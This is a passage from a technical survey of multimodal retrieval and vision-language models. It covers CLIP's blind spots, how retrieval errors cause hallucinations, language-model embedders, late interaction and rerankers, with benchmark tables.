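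The improvement was also uneven. For pairs in which an object changes, such as water turning into ice and ice turning into water, the group score rose from 6.3 to 12.5 per cent. For pairs that swap the order of two actions, which make up about half of the benchmark, it rose from 2.7 to 2.9 per cent. Training on reversed clips therefore seems to help a model learn the direction of a change, but not the order of two separate actions. CLAP-style models have the same difficulty with the order of sounds.

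### Wrong outcomes and wrong objects

In *GenState-AI*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare errors about what happens in a video with errors about which objects appear in it. They used a video generator to make five-second clips from short prompts, checked them by hand and kept 956. One of the 195 queries describes two apples on a shelf and a hand adding a third. One wrong clip shows oranges instead of apples, and another shows the hand taking an apple away.

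The table gives the share of cases in which a system scored the right clip above the wrong one, in per cent, averaged over four kinds of scene. LanguageBind is a dual encoder, while the Qwen3-VL system scores these clips with a reranker:

| System | Wrong object | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind | 92.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 92.4 | 77.0 |

Both systems reject wrong objects much more reliably than wrong outcomes. When LanguageBind ranked all three clips for a query, the right clip came first in 107 of 154 cases, the wrong outcome in 45 and the wrong object in two. The averages give groups of 21 to 24 queries as much weight as a group of 88. Counting every query equally raises the Qwen3-VL system's score for rejecting wrong outcomes to 83 per cent, still below its 95 per cent for wrong objects.

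These clips are less closely matched than RTime's. The generator made each one separately, so lighting, camera position and the look of the objects can differ, and a system may be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The outcome may also be visible in a single frame, since the shelf ends up with either three apples or one. A single frame can't distinguish a reversed clip from the original, because both contain exactly the same frames.

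Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the last frame of each clip. LanguageBind's score for wrong outcomes fell from 68.5 to 61.5 per cent, which means that much of its ability to reject them does not depend on the earlier frames. The Qwen3-VL system's score fell from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent, close to guessing. This drop does not show that the system uses the order of the frames, because the earlier frames also show how many apples there were at the start. Showing it the same frames in reverse would be a better test.

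## How missed details become hallucinations

A hallucination is a fluent statement that the image, the sound or the retrieved source does not support. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reports two lamps in a picture of three.

Details that CLIP misses can lead to hallucinations in two ways. Many multimodal language models receive images through a CLIP-style encoder, so a detail that the encoder drops never reaches the language model. Other systems look up evidence by similarity before they answer, so a missed detail can make them retrieve the wrong page. The lookup depends entirely on the similarity score, but a language model usually works from the patch features and never computes a cosine similarity, so a detail that the score doesn't reflect may still reach it.

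### Pictures that CLIP hardly tells apart

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They call these pairs "CLIP-blind".

The MMVP test has 300 questions about visible differences between the pictures in 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model answers the question for each picture separately and passes a pair only if both answers are right, which guessing would achieve for 25 per cent of pairs. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly, or about 92 per cent of pairs if their errors were independent. Of the models of the time, only OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more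 than 50 points behind people. LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Bard all scored below 25 per cent.

As on What's Up, pair scores below 25 per cent suggest that the models often gave the same answer for both pictures. The encoder's outputs for the two pictures might be too similar, or the language model might tend to give the same answer whatever the picture shows.

To connect the errors to CLIP, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine visual patterns. They turned some of the questions into captions and tested CLIP-style models on matching them to the pictures, with 15 pairs per pattern. The table gives the share of pairs matched correctly, in per cent, for OpenAI's CLIP and for DFN, a larger model that had the best average:

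| Pattern | OpenAI CLIP | DFN |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Presence of a feature | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| State or condition | 20.0 | 73.3 |
| Number | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Position | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Structure | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Text in the image | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 39.3 |

Because a single pair changes a pattern's score by 6.7 points, *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the patterns individually.

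LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP's encoder, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. Tong and colleagues conclude that CLIP passes its weaknesses on to these models. But with only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. Some patterns may also be hard for any model, which would produce a correlation even if the encoder were not the cause.

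High similarity also doesn't prove that a detail is missing. Two vectors of length one with a similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart. A photograph and its mirror image are much closer, with a similarity of about 0.995. Yet Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used probes to determine from the vector which side an object was on, and the probes were usually right.

Huang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They selected pairs from COCO by nearly the same rule and wrote 800 questions about them. GPT-4V answered 74.5 per cent correctly, scoring 100 per cent on shape, 60 on counting and 28 on orientation. They graded each answer separately, so the total is not comparable with an MMVP score. If errors were independent, GPT-4V would have answered both questions correctly for about 56 per cent of pairs. Pictures that CLIP confuses therefore don't necessarily mislead a language model, though GPT-4V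 clearly did poorly on orientation. OpenAI has not published which image encoder GPT-4V uses, so its errors are weak evidence about CLIP.

### The same encoder with a language model attached

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested the causal claim more directly. They compared CLIP with three multimodal language models that use its image encoder with exactly the same weights. CLIP chose between captions by cosine similarity. For the language models, the score of a caption was the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the figure showed it. The table gives the share of pairs in which both choices were right, in per cent. Guessing would give 25 throughout:

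| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Phi-3-V | LLaMA-3-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What's Up, left or right of furniture | 1.9 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| What's Up, on or under furniture | 23.3 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 64.1 |
| What's Up, left or right on a tabletop | 10.8 | 97.1 | 100 | 100 |
| What's Up, in front or behind | 7.8 | 52.9 | 26.5 | 47.1 |
| Winoground | 27.8 | 39.8 | 35.8 | 46.3 |
| MMVP | 14.0 | 36.0 | 30.7 | 50.0 |

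The encoder's output must contain information about left and right, because the language models receive the picture only through the encoder. Even on MMVP, which Tong and colleagues built from CLIP's apparent blind spots, the language models did much better than CLIP's own similarity score. Scores also differ by up to 19 points between language models that use the same encoder, so the rest of the model matters a good deal.

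LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0 per cent on MMVP in Li and colleagues' test, but below 25 per cent in Tong and colleagues' test. Li and colleagues converted the questions into captions and compared their probabilities instead of grading written answers. A model may assign the right caption a higher probability and still write the wrong answer, so MMVP may partly measure how well a model turns internal information into text.

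### Patch features, training data and text encoder

To find out what gives the language models their advantage, Li and colleagues first trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model received only CLIP's summary vector. It got 8.7 per cent of the left–right furniture pairs correct, compared with 68.9 per cent for a similarly trained version with all 576 patch features.

They conclude that the patch features hold the detailed information. Those features help, but the experiment does not show that the summary vector lacks the information. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's probes could tell left from right using the pooled vectors of similar models for these same photographs. LLaVA's training may not have taught the language model to extract this information from one vector.

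Next, Li and colleagues gave CLIP some of the language models' advantages, one at a time. They kept the image encoder frozen and trained on LLaVA-1.5's data. The table shows the results on the same left–right pairs, in per cent:

| Change to CLIP | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5's training data | 1.9 |
| The same data, with reversed captions as hard negatives | 1.0 |
| Patch features | 9.7 |
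| Patch features with added position information | 22.3 |
| The same, with several text vectors per caption | 0.0 |
| The same, with a text encoder made from Llama 3 | 10.7 |

In the rows with patch features, training weighted each patch by how well it matched the caption. In the test, the plain patch model averaged all patches regardless of their order, which may explain why explicit position information helped. But every version stayed below 25 per cent, and better data, a stronger text encoder and unfreezing SigLIP's image encoder during fine-tuning all failed to solve the problem. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to train models from scratch or with larger batches, so other data might still work at that scale.

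Li and colleagues' last experiment worked much better. They turned LLaVA-1.5 into an embedding model, using its final internal vector for each image or caption, and fine-tuned it with a contrastive loss. When the image prompt included the question, cosine similarity picked the right captions for 95.1 per cent of pairs. Without the question, it got none right. A single vector and a dot product can therefore distinguish left from right if the model receives the question when it encodes the image. A search index cannot use this directly, because it has to encode its images before anyone asks a question.

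Tong and colleagues' claim that the encoder loses the details CLIP's similarity misses is therefore wrong for at least some details, though it may hold for others. LLaMA-3-V failed on half of the MMVP pairs, and some of the information it needed may be absent from CLIP's patch features.

A model may improve with a second encoder even if it could have found the same information in the first. Tong and colleagues fed LLaVA a blend of CLIP and DINOv2 features, which improved its answers about visual details but made it worse at following instructions. Placing the two encoders' features side by side gave a similar benefit without weakening instruction following. Li and colleagues gained about as much, 6 per cent, with CLIP's encoder alone, by changing how LLaVA-1.5 chooses its words so that the image has more influence.

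### Newer models and encoders

Later research also traces many errors to stages after the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) switched off parts of the attention in three models built on CLIP. They found that the language model could immediately use information in CLIP's features, and that it largely compensated when those features contained less context from the rest of the image.

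*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well the internal vectors for an image can separate it into objects and regions. This ability increased through the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply. Such models still do poorly on vision-centred tests despite strong encoders, which suggests that they use some of the visual information badly. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B similarly loses information about the direction of an action in its last layers.

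A language model can also answer from patterns learned in training rather than from the image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic visual illusions so that the right answer changed. Many current models still gave the original answer, probably because they had memorised the well-known version. The study also considers low resolution and poor visual features as causes, so memorisation may not explain every error. Where the model does not use the image, a better encoder alone will not fix the error.

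Training on images and text still seems to be the best basis for a vision encoder. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three small language models and tested all 210 combinations on 11 benchmarks. Encoders trained with text ranked highest, especially the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families.

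The table compares three of them, each with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column is POPE, a test of object hallucination that asks whether a named object is in the picture. All scores are on a scale up to 100 except the average, which includes caption scores on a different scale:

| Encoder and image width in pixels | Average of 11 tests | Reading text in photographs | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
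| OpenAI CLIP, 224 | 49.8 | 32.6 | 89.2 |
| SigLIP 2, 224 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 89.4 |
| SigLIP 2, 512 | 55.0 | 47.8 | 84.9 |

At the same resolution, the newer encoder was better overall but hardly different on object hallucination. The higher-resolution version was much better at reading text and somewhat worse on POPE. The language model also affects the POPE score. The largest SigLIP 2 encoder at 384 pixels scored 91.8 with Qwen3 and 84.7 with Qwen2.5. POPE only tests whether a model can tell which objects are present, so a model could do well on it and still get the objects' colours or positions wrong.

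### From a lookalike plant to a false answer

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents or images and gives them to a language model along with the question. The retrieved facts are meant to reduce hallucinations, but retrieving the wrong item can introduce new errors.

*Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A user submits a photograph of a plant from the mint family, Lamiaceae, and asks which family it belongs to. The system runs a Google reverse image search on the photograph and takes a screenshot of the results, which show horehound, a similar-looking plant. The language model receives the photograph, the question and the screenshot, and answers that the plant is in "the horehound family". Without the screenshot, the same model correctly names the mint family.

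The model made a second error after the search returned the wrong plant. Horehound belongs to the mint family, so a model with that information could still have given the right answer. Instead, it presented the plant's name as the name of a family. If the user had asked for the species, even an answer faithful to the retrieved page would have been false, and checking it against the page would not have revealed the error, because only the photograph contradicts it.

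Google's search in this example may use a different similarity measure from CLIP's, but CLIP-style models make the same kind of mistake. In *Beyond Visual Similarity*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used EVA-CLIP, a later relative of CLIP, to search for a photograph of a white-necked raven. The right species came fifth, behind similar-looking birds. A system that used only the first result would have based its answer on facts about another bird.

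*RAG-Check* (Mortaheb, Khojastepour et al., 2025) separates three points at which a system that answers questions using retrieved images can go wrong. The search may select irrelevant items, the model that describes the selected images may add false details, and the language model may make further errors when writing the answer. The method scores each selected image for relevance to the query and each factual statement in the answer for correctness against the selected images. A faithful answer about the wrong bird would have low relevance and high correctness, while a false statement about the right bird would have high relevance and low correctness.

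Mortaheb and colleagues then kept CLIP as the search model and compared five ways of generating the answer. GPT-4o scored about 20 points higher for the correctness of its statements than the other systems, which scored between 60 and 68 per cent. Much of the hallucination in the other systems therefore arose after the search. The model that scored correctness agreed with human judgements for 91 per cent of statements, so small differences between systems mean little.

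### Changing only the retriever

The clearest way to measure the effect of search errors is to replace the retriever and leave the rest of the system alone. Xu and colleagues did this with five systems that answer questions about pictures using Wikipedia. They replaced each system's retriever with their own, KBMR, which also compares single vectors by cosine similarity but computes them with a multimodal language model. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the change on two collections of questions, Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA) and InfoSeek, in per cent:

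| System | E-VQA, before | E-VQA, after | InfoSeek, before | InfoSeek, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoSight without reranker | 19.4 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| EchoSight with reranker | 41.8 | 51.0 | 31.3 | 39.2 |
| ReflectiVA | 29.2 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 48.6 |
| MMKB-RAG | 35.9 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 45.7 |
| OMGM | 50.2 | 54.7 | 43.5 | 50.8 |

Every system improved by 4.5 to 9.3 points. Systems that reorder the search results improved about as much as the others, since reordering cannot add a page that the search didn't return.

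KBMR's training examples mattered at least as much as the type of model, so the comparison does not show that CLIP-style encoders are inherently worse. KBMR was trained on 600,000 examples from the training sets of these benchmarks and one other. When trained with random wrong candidates, it ranked the right article first for only 9.1 per cent of E-VQA queries, below EVA-CLIP's 13.3 per cent. With carefully chosen wrong candidates and graded labels, it reached 24.7 per cent.

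A simple formula connects search accuracy and answer accuracy. Let r be the share of questions for which the system finds the right page, a the accuracy with the right page and b the accuracy with a wrong one. The overall accuracy is

$$A=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

If a and b stay the same, each extra point of search accuracy adds a − b points of answer accuracy. EchoSight's results without its reranker give a rough estimate of a − b, assuming that the system originally used EVA-CLIP and answers from the first page. On E-VQA, the share of questions for which the right page came first rose by 11.4 points and answer accuracy rose by 8.2, so a − b is about 0.72. On InfoSeek, the increases were 14.7 and 8.3 points, which gives 0.56. By this estimate, more than half of the additional correct pages led to additional correct answers.

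These systems compare photographs with other photographs, whereas *VisRet* (2025) tests text-to-image search, with CLIP retrieving images and GPT-4o answering questions. On one of two benchmarks, GPT-4o's answers were slightly worse with CLIP's top image for the text query than with no image. VisRet instead generates an image from the query and searches with that, which raised accuracy on both benchmarks, to 53.8 and 70.0 per cent. On the second benchmark, one image found this way helped more than ten found with the original text. The encoder and answering model were the same, so the improvement came from changing the query.

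*WikiSeeker* (2026) also refined the query and kept the answering model fixed. Accuracy rose by 11.6 per cent on E-VQA and 11.8 per cent on InfoSeek. *Learning to Search* (2026) suggests that the language model could not have answered as well without retrieved evidence. When a system was asked again, without the evidence, questions it had answered correctly with the right evidence, its accuracy dropped substantially.

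### The right page is not enough

Giving a model more articles does not always make up for a poor ranking. In *mRAG*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on E-VQA with Qwen2-VL-7B as the answering model. The right article was first for 66.4 per cent of the questions and among the first five for 80.8 per cent. But giving the model five articles instead of one lowered answer accuracy by 0.2 or 2.1 points, depending on which of two models graded the answers. The additional articles also brought in more irrelevant text, and models tend to give most weight to what comes first.

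In Hu and colleagues' tests, the model also made many errors after a successful search. Given only the first article, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 41.8 per cent of the questions correctly, as judged by GPT-4.1. Even if it had a right article for every question it answered correctly, it failed on at least 37 per cent of the questions for which it had one. Asking it to check the articles one by one, and to move on to the next if an answer lacked support, raised accuracy to 45.7 per cent.

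The absolute figures are uncertain because the other grading model, InternVL3, accepted only 17.7 per cent of the original answers. The search was also easier than in Xu and colleagues' test because Hu and colleagues cut the collection from two million articles to 50,000.

### When retrieved images do harm

Let c be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without looking anything up. Retrieval improves the overall accuracy only if A is greater than c, which means

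$$r>\frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly when given the right page and 10 per cent when given a wrong one. If it answers 15 per cent correctly without retrieval, retrieval improves its accuracy when the search finds the right page more than 10 per cent of the time. If it answers half correctly without retrieval, the search has to find the right page more than 80 per cent of the time.

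Du and colleagues measured the effect with three models and the Google image search from the plant example. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without retrieved images, then with them for every question, then with MMA-RAG, their method for deciding when to use them:

| Model | InfoSeek | OK-VQA | E-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.9 / 23.3 / 23.9 | 58.5 / 62.2 / 62.4 | 14.1 / 19.8 / 20.0 |
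| Idefics2 | 14.2 / 17.2 / 20.3 | 58.7 / 56.7 / 60.1 | 12.7 / 14.1 / 14.6 |
| Idefics3 | 8.5 / 17.5 / 18.1 | 46.0 / 56.6 / 58.3 | 6.3 / 12.5 / 12.6 |

Retrieved images helped on average in eight of the nine cases and hurt in one, Idefics2 on OK-VQA. The first figure in each cell comes from prompts with worked examples, which sometimes did worse than plain prompts. Comparing with the better of the two prompts makes some gains smaller, but retrieved images still help in eight of the nine cases.

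Average accuracy can improve even when many individual answers are wrong. MMA-RAG tries to avoid these errors with a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors for the question and image, both with and without the retrieved screenshot. It predicts whether the model will answer correctly only with retrieval, only without it, in both cases or in neither. This improved results by 0.1 to 3.4 points over using the retrieved images every time. Du and colleagues attribute the smallest gains to a low share of harmful retrieval results. The method still has to run the search and process the screenshot before it can reject it, so it doesn't reduce the work of searching.

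The best policy depended on the questions. Using the images only when the classifier predicted they were necessary worked better on OK-VQA, which relies largely on general knowledge. Using them unless the classifier predicted harm worked better on InfoSeek and E-VQA, which ask about specific species, buildings and other entities. This fits the formula, because models can answer far more of the OK-VQA questions without help.

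### Similarity scores as caption graders

Researchers also use similarity scores to judge whether a text fits an image or a recording. For example, LAION used CLIP to filter the image–text pairs in LAION-400M, and music researchers use CLAP to measure how well generated music follows its prompt. They can use such scores to reject a caption about the wrong subject, but the scores are a poor check on details.

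Suppose a correct caption has a similarity of 0.300 to its image. With the average differences that Xue and colleagues measured, a wrong category would lower this to about 0.241, but a wrong detail only to 0.298. A filter with a cut-off of 0.27 would remove the caption with the wrong category and keep the one with the wrong detail. Raising the cut-off to 0.299 would remove both, along with many correct captions that score slightly lower. CLIP may even score a caption with a false detail above a correct one, as it often does with half-truths. Captions with false details therefore remain in the filtered data, and the next model trains on them.

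Mortaheb and colleagues compared several relevance scores with human ratings. For each of 1,000 questions, people rated the five COCO images that CLIP had ranked highest. For each pair of images with different ratings, a relevance score received points equal to the difference if it ranked the pair in the same order as people did, and no points otherwise. The average was 0.879 for their relevance model and 0.689 for the best CLIP model. CLIP was at a disadvantage because it had already selected the five images and its scores for them were probably close together. Still, the relevance model uses the same type of CLIP image encoder with a language model attached, so the result fits Li and colleagues' finding that much of the useful information is in the encoder's output but not in the similarity score.

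A second result from that study is less informative. When the relevance model selected the images, the average relevance of the first image rose from 41 to 89.5 per cent, but the same model also measured relevance, so its selections were bound to score higher. The model also took 35 times as long as CLIP to score the images.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a score can be used to tell if two photographs show the same entity, such as the same species or building. EVA-CLIP gave the matching pair a higher similarity score than the non-matching pair 79 per cent of the time. A multimodal language model given both photographs together was right 91 per cent of the time.

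Du and colleagues also tried using CLIP similarity to decide when to use retrieved images. In eight of nine cases, this gave worse answers than always using them. So although the score measures how well images and text match, it was a poor guide to whether a result would help.

An audio generator and the model that grades its output can share a weakness. AudioLDM generates sound from a CLAP vector, which contains little information about the order of sounds, and a CLAP score will hardly change if the sounds are in the wrong order. Using the same embedding model for both is a poor choice because the grader needs to detect the details that the generator misses.

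## Richer scoring: language-model embedders, many vectors per item and rerankers

Most of the fixes described so far keep one vector per item, one per query and cosine similarity between them. A search system can instead compute its vectors with a multimodal language model, store many vectors per item, or check the first results with a reranker, a slower model that processes the query and a candidate together. In practice, these options differ mainly in whether the extra work happens once per item or again for every query.

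### Making a language model output one vector

A language model computes an internal vector at every position of its input before it predicts the next word. An embedder built on one uses one of these vectors instead of the prediction. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such embedder, Qwen3-VL-Embedding. Its input is an instruction, then the text, image or video, then an end marker. Each position can only use information from earlier ones, so the vector at the end marker can include information from the whole input. The marker's vector in the last layer is the embedding, with 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger.

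A language-model embedder is still a dual encoder, because queries and items pass through the same network separately. As with CLIP, an item's vector is fixed before any query arrives.

Training starts with a contrastive loss on machine-written examples and continues on better data, with hard negatives that the partly trained model finds itself. The loss ignores any candidate that scores more than 0.1 above the right one, because it is probably a correct match that nobody labelled. In the last stage, the embedder learns to imitate a reranker:

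$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{c}r_c\,\log p_c$$

The sum covers one right candidate and several wrong ones for the same query. For each candidate c, r_c is the probability given by the reranker and p_c the probability given by the embedder. If the reranker gives a near miss a probability of 0.3 and an irrelevant item almost nothing, the embedder learns that difference, whereas the ordinary loss labels both as wrong.

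For the smaller model, this stage raised the image retrieval score from 72.4 to 78.8 but lowered the image classification score from 71.2 to 61.8. Merging the weights from before and after the stage gave 74.8 on retrieval and 70.3 on classification. The larger model averaged 77.8 across the 78 datasets of the MMEB-V2 benchmark, the best score in January 2026.

### Where these embedders do better

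Halbe, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *VeRVE*, built a similar embedder with seven billion parameters and compared it with CLIP-style models on video collections that it had not trained on. The table gives R@1 for finding a video from text, in per cent:

| Model | MSR-VTT | DiDeMo | MSVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 40.9 | 32.4 | 46.5 |
| LanguageBind | 42.1 | 35.6 | 50.0 |
| VeRVE embedder | 46.8 | 46.6 | 49.8 |

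The lead is largest on DiDeMo, where each query is a paragraph describing several moments of the video, and disappears on MSVD, where each query is a single caption. A language model may therefore help most with long queries, although these models also differ in size and training data.

For plain image search, the advantage is less clear. Huynh, Luong and Shrivastava tested OmniRet, an embedder for text, images, video and sound, in *Efficient and High-Fidelity Omni Modality Retrieval* (2026). Its average recall for finding images from text was 46.9 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for PE-Core, a CLIP-style model. For finding videos, OmniRet scored 43.2 per cent and PE-Core 29.5 per cent.

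Language-model embedders can also encode a query that combines several kinds of input, such as a video clip and the request "but in the snow". On a test of such video queries, VeRVE achieved an R@1 of 55.5 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for the best earlier system.

Embedders with better average scores can still miss fine details. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B often confuses clips with their reversed copies. In ReasonAudio's controlled test, an embedder did barely better than guessing, although its own backbone could often answer correctly.

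### Learning video search from captions

Tzachor, Samuel and Ben-Ari (2026) found in *VidVec* that a video language model is a usable embedder even before retrieval training. Vectors from layer 24 of VideoLLaMA3 gave an R@1 of 42.1 per cent on MSR-VTT. Later layers worked less well because they specialise in predicting the next word.

They then trained the model on about 60,000 pairs of texts, each a detailed description of a video and a short summary of it. The vision encoder stayed frozen and the training used no video. For comparison, they trained the same model on the videos themselves, paired with short captions:

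| Training | Time | MSR-VTT, R@1 | DiDeMo, R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos, about 3,500 examples | under 0.5 hours | 43.3 | 35.8 |
| Videos, about 60,000 examples | about 10 hours | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| Text only, about 60,000 examples | under 0.5 hours | 52.5 | 53.7 |

Text-only training took much less compute than full video training and worked at least as well, leading by about seven queries on MSR-VTT and 23 on DiDeMo. As with TARA, the method works because the same layers process text and video, and the model had already learned from videos.

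The absolute scores are higher than a search engine would achieve, because Tzachor and colleagues adjust each similarity using all the other queries in the test. A search engine usually receives one query at a time. Without the adjustment, R@1 is 48.9 per cent on MSR-VTT and 43.0 per cent on DiDeMo.

Tzachor and colleagues tested whether text-only training misses particular details by altering the captions of 20 videos and measuring how much each caption's similarity to its video fell. Changing a visual attribute lowered the similarity by 0.07 for the text-only model and 0.08 for the video-trained one. Changing the order of events lowered it by only 0.02 and 0.04, and changing a spatial relation had little effect on either model. Both models therefore respond more to attributes than to order or position, and training on videos may help somewhat with order. But the test used only 20 videos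 and compared captions rather than videos.

### Losing less when pooling

OmniRet still uses one vector per item but computes it from more of the language model's output. It condenses that output into 128 vectors and projects them onto 4,096 directions, which gives 128 numbers per direction. For each direction, it sorts the numbers, compares them with learned reference values and keeps the largest result. This preserves some differences that averaging would remove. For example, −1 and 1 have the same average as 0 and 0 but a different maximum.

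In a shortened training run, the method reached an average recall of 50.2 per cent. Using only the vector at the end marker gave 43.4 per cent, and storing 16 vectors per item gave 49.8 per cent. The 16-vector version had to train with smaller batches, which may have lowered its recall.

Part of the gain may come from the longer vector, because the method scored 47.5 with 1,536 numbers instead of 4,096. But it scored 48.7 with only 1,024, so differences of about a point mean little. Huynh and colleagues measured ordinary retrieval in these comparisons, so the results don't show whether the new pooling preserves binding or order.

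### One best match for every word

Late interaction stores a vector for every region of an image and computes one for every word of the query. Each word takes the region that matches it best, and the score is the sum of these matches:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i\max_j\;q_i\cdot d_j$$

Here q_i is the vector of word i and d_j is the vector of region j. Each region vector describes only a small part of the picture, so it does not have to encode which colour belongs to which object in the whole scene, but this alone does not solve binding.

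Take the query "red square, blue circle", and let red, blue, square and circle be four directions at right angles. The region showing a red square has the vector (red + square)/√2, and the other regions follow the same pattern. The right picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and the swapped one a blue square and a red circle. Suppose first that each word's vector represents only that word. Then suppose that the text encoder mixes the colour into the noun, so that "square" also has the vector (red + square)/√2:

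| Query word | Right picture, separate words | Swapped picture, separate words | Right picture, words in context | Swapped picture, words in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| square | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| blue | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| circle | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sum | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.41 | 2.41 |

The two pictures score the same when each word is encoded separately, because "red" can match the circle while "square" matches the blue square. If the words are encoded in context, the right picture scores clearly higher. A best-match sum can therefore recognise the right pairing, but only if the text encoder has learned to attach colours to nouns.

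Summing each word's best match among the image regions does not by itself capture relations or negation. The sum stays the same if the regions change places, so it cannot reflect "left of" unless the region vectors record position in a way that the words can match. In a query for a street without cars, the word "cars" matches a picture full of cars and raises its score, unless the encoder has changed the word's vector in response to "without".

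Storing many vectors per item brings a modest gain on ordinary searches of document pages. Li and colleagues compared their single-vector embedders with late-interaction models. At eight billion parameters, the best late-interaction model averaged 77.7 on six benchmarks, and their embedder averaged 75.8.

Calvet and Toledano (2025), in *Cross-modal Attention Architectures for Language-Based Audio Retrieval*, tried a softer version for sound, matching each word with a weighted mixture of the recording's vectors instead of the single best one. On Clotho, its R@1 was 25.8 per cent, against 25.3 for their ordinary dual encoder. Averaging the scores of these two models and a third raised R@1 to 27.7. The audio encoder produced only about one vector per ten seconds, so a word had little chance of matching a short sound in isolation.

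### Dense similarity maps

The best-match sum discards where each match was found. Kang and colleagues, who argued that no single-vector space can meet all their conditions, keep that information. They compute the cosine similarity between every word vector and every patch vector from a frozen CLIP model, producing a table with 30 rows and 197 columns. A small convolutional network then computes a score from local patterns in the table.

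Learning the score matters because CLIP's training never compared individual words with image patches. Kang and colleagues found that the word for an object often has a low similarity to the patches that show it. Adding up each word's highest patch similarity could therefore favour the wrong regions, but a network can learn that a low similarity may indicate a match.

Words such as "above" and "left of" have no patches of their own. The method replaces each of their rows with a fixed random pattern, which tells the network which relation the caption contains. Training used about 20,000 examples with swapped colours, reversed positions or negated objects. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the version trained on COCO photographs:

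| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP | Dense maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, CLEVR | 25.0 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| Binding, ARO attributes | 50.0 | 61.8 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| Relations, What's Up | 25.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 63.7 |
| Relations, COCO | 50.0 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 72.4 |
| Negation, NegBench on COCO | 25.0 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 48.6 |

The improvement is largest for relations, where the table's columns preserve each patch's position. Binding on CLEVR remains poor. For negation, SpaceVLM reached 66.3 per cent with a similar CLIP model by splitting the query.

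Without the fixed rows, a version trained on synthetic pictures scored 48.6 per cent on What's Up instead of 62.6. The rows also limit the method to relations on a prepared list, which treats "behind" as a synonym of "above" and "in front of" as a synonym of "below". These synonyms may suit photographs of a tabletop, but they are wrong for a lamp above a table, which is not behind it. When a language model added new relation words to the list, accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped objects was 63.8 per cent, slightly above CLIP's 60.2.

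Kang and colleagues also trained a small network on CLIP's single vectors. It scored near chance on What's Up, which they take as support for their claim that single vectors cannot be fixed. But a small transformer trained on the dense maps did just as badly, at 29.4 per cent, even though the maps contained enough information for the convolutional network. One small network's failure is therefore weak evidence that its input lacks the information.

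The method also loses some of CLIP's classification accuracy. On a collection of flower photographs, accuracy fell from 67.7 to 43.7 per cent, which is more than the minimal loss Kang and colleagues describe.

### Processing query and candidate together

A reranker's attention layers connect the words of the query directly with the parts of the candidate, as *Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence* (2026), a survey of document search, explains. The model can use a query word such as "left" while it processes the picture, so the picture's representation doesn't have to include in advance the details needed for every possible query.

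Qwen3-VL-Reranker receives an instruction, a query and a candidate, and must answer whether the candidate fits. Its score compares the model's raw outputs for the two possible answers:

$$s=\sigma\big(\text{logit}(\text{yes})-\text{logit}(\text{no})\big)$$

The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. LLaVA-1.5 used nearly the same kind of score on What's Up and distinguished left from right far more reliably than cosine similarity did with the same image encoder. A reranker can thus use details that the first search misses, but some details, such as the duration of sounds, remain hard even for models that process the query and candidate together.

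Li and colleagues let the smaller embedder find 100 candidates per query and then reordered them. The last row shows the larger embedder searching alone, with its video score averaged over the same two kinds of video task:

| System | Images | Videos | Document pages |
|---|---|---|---|
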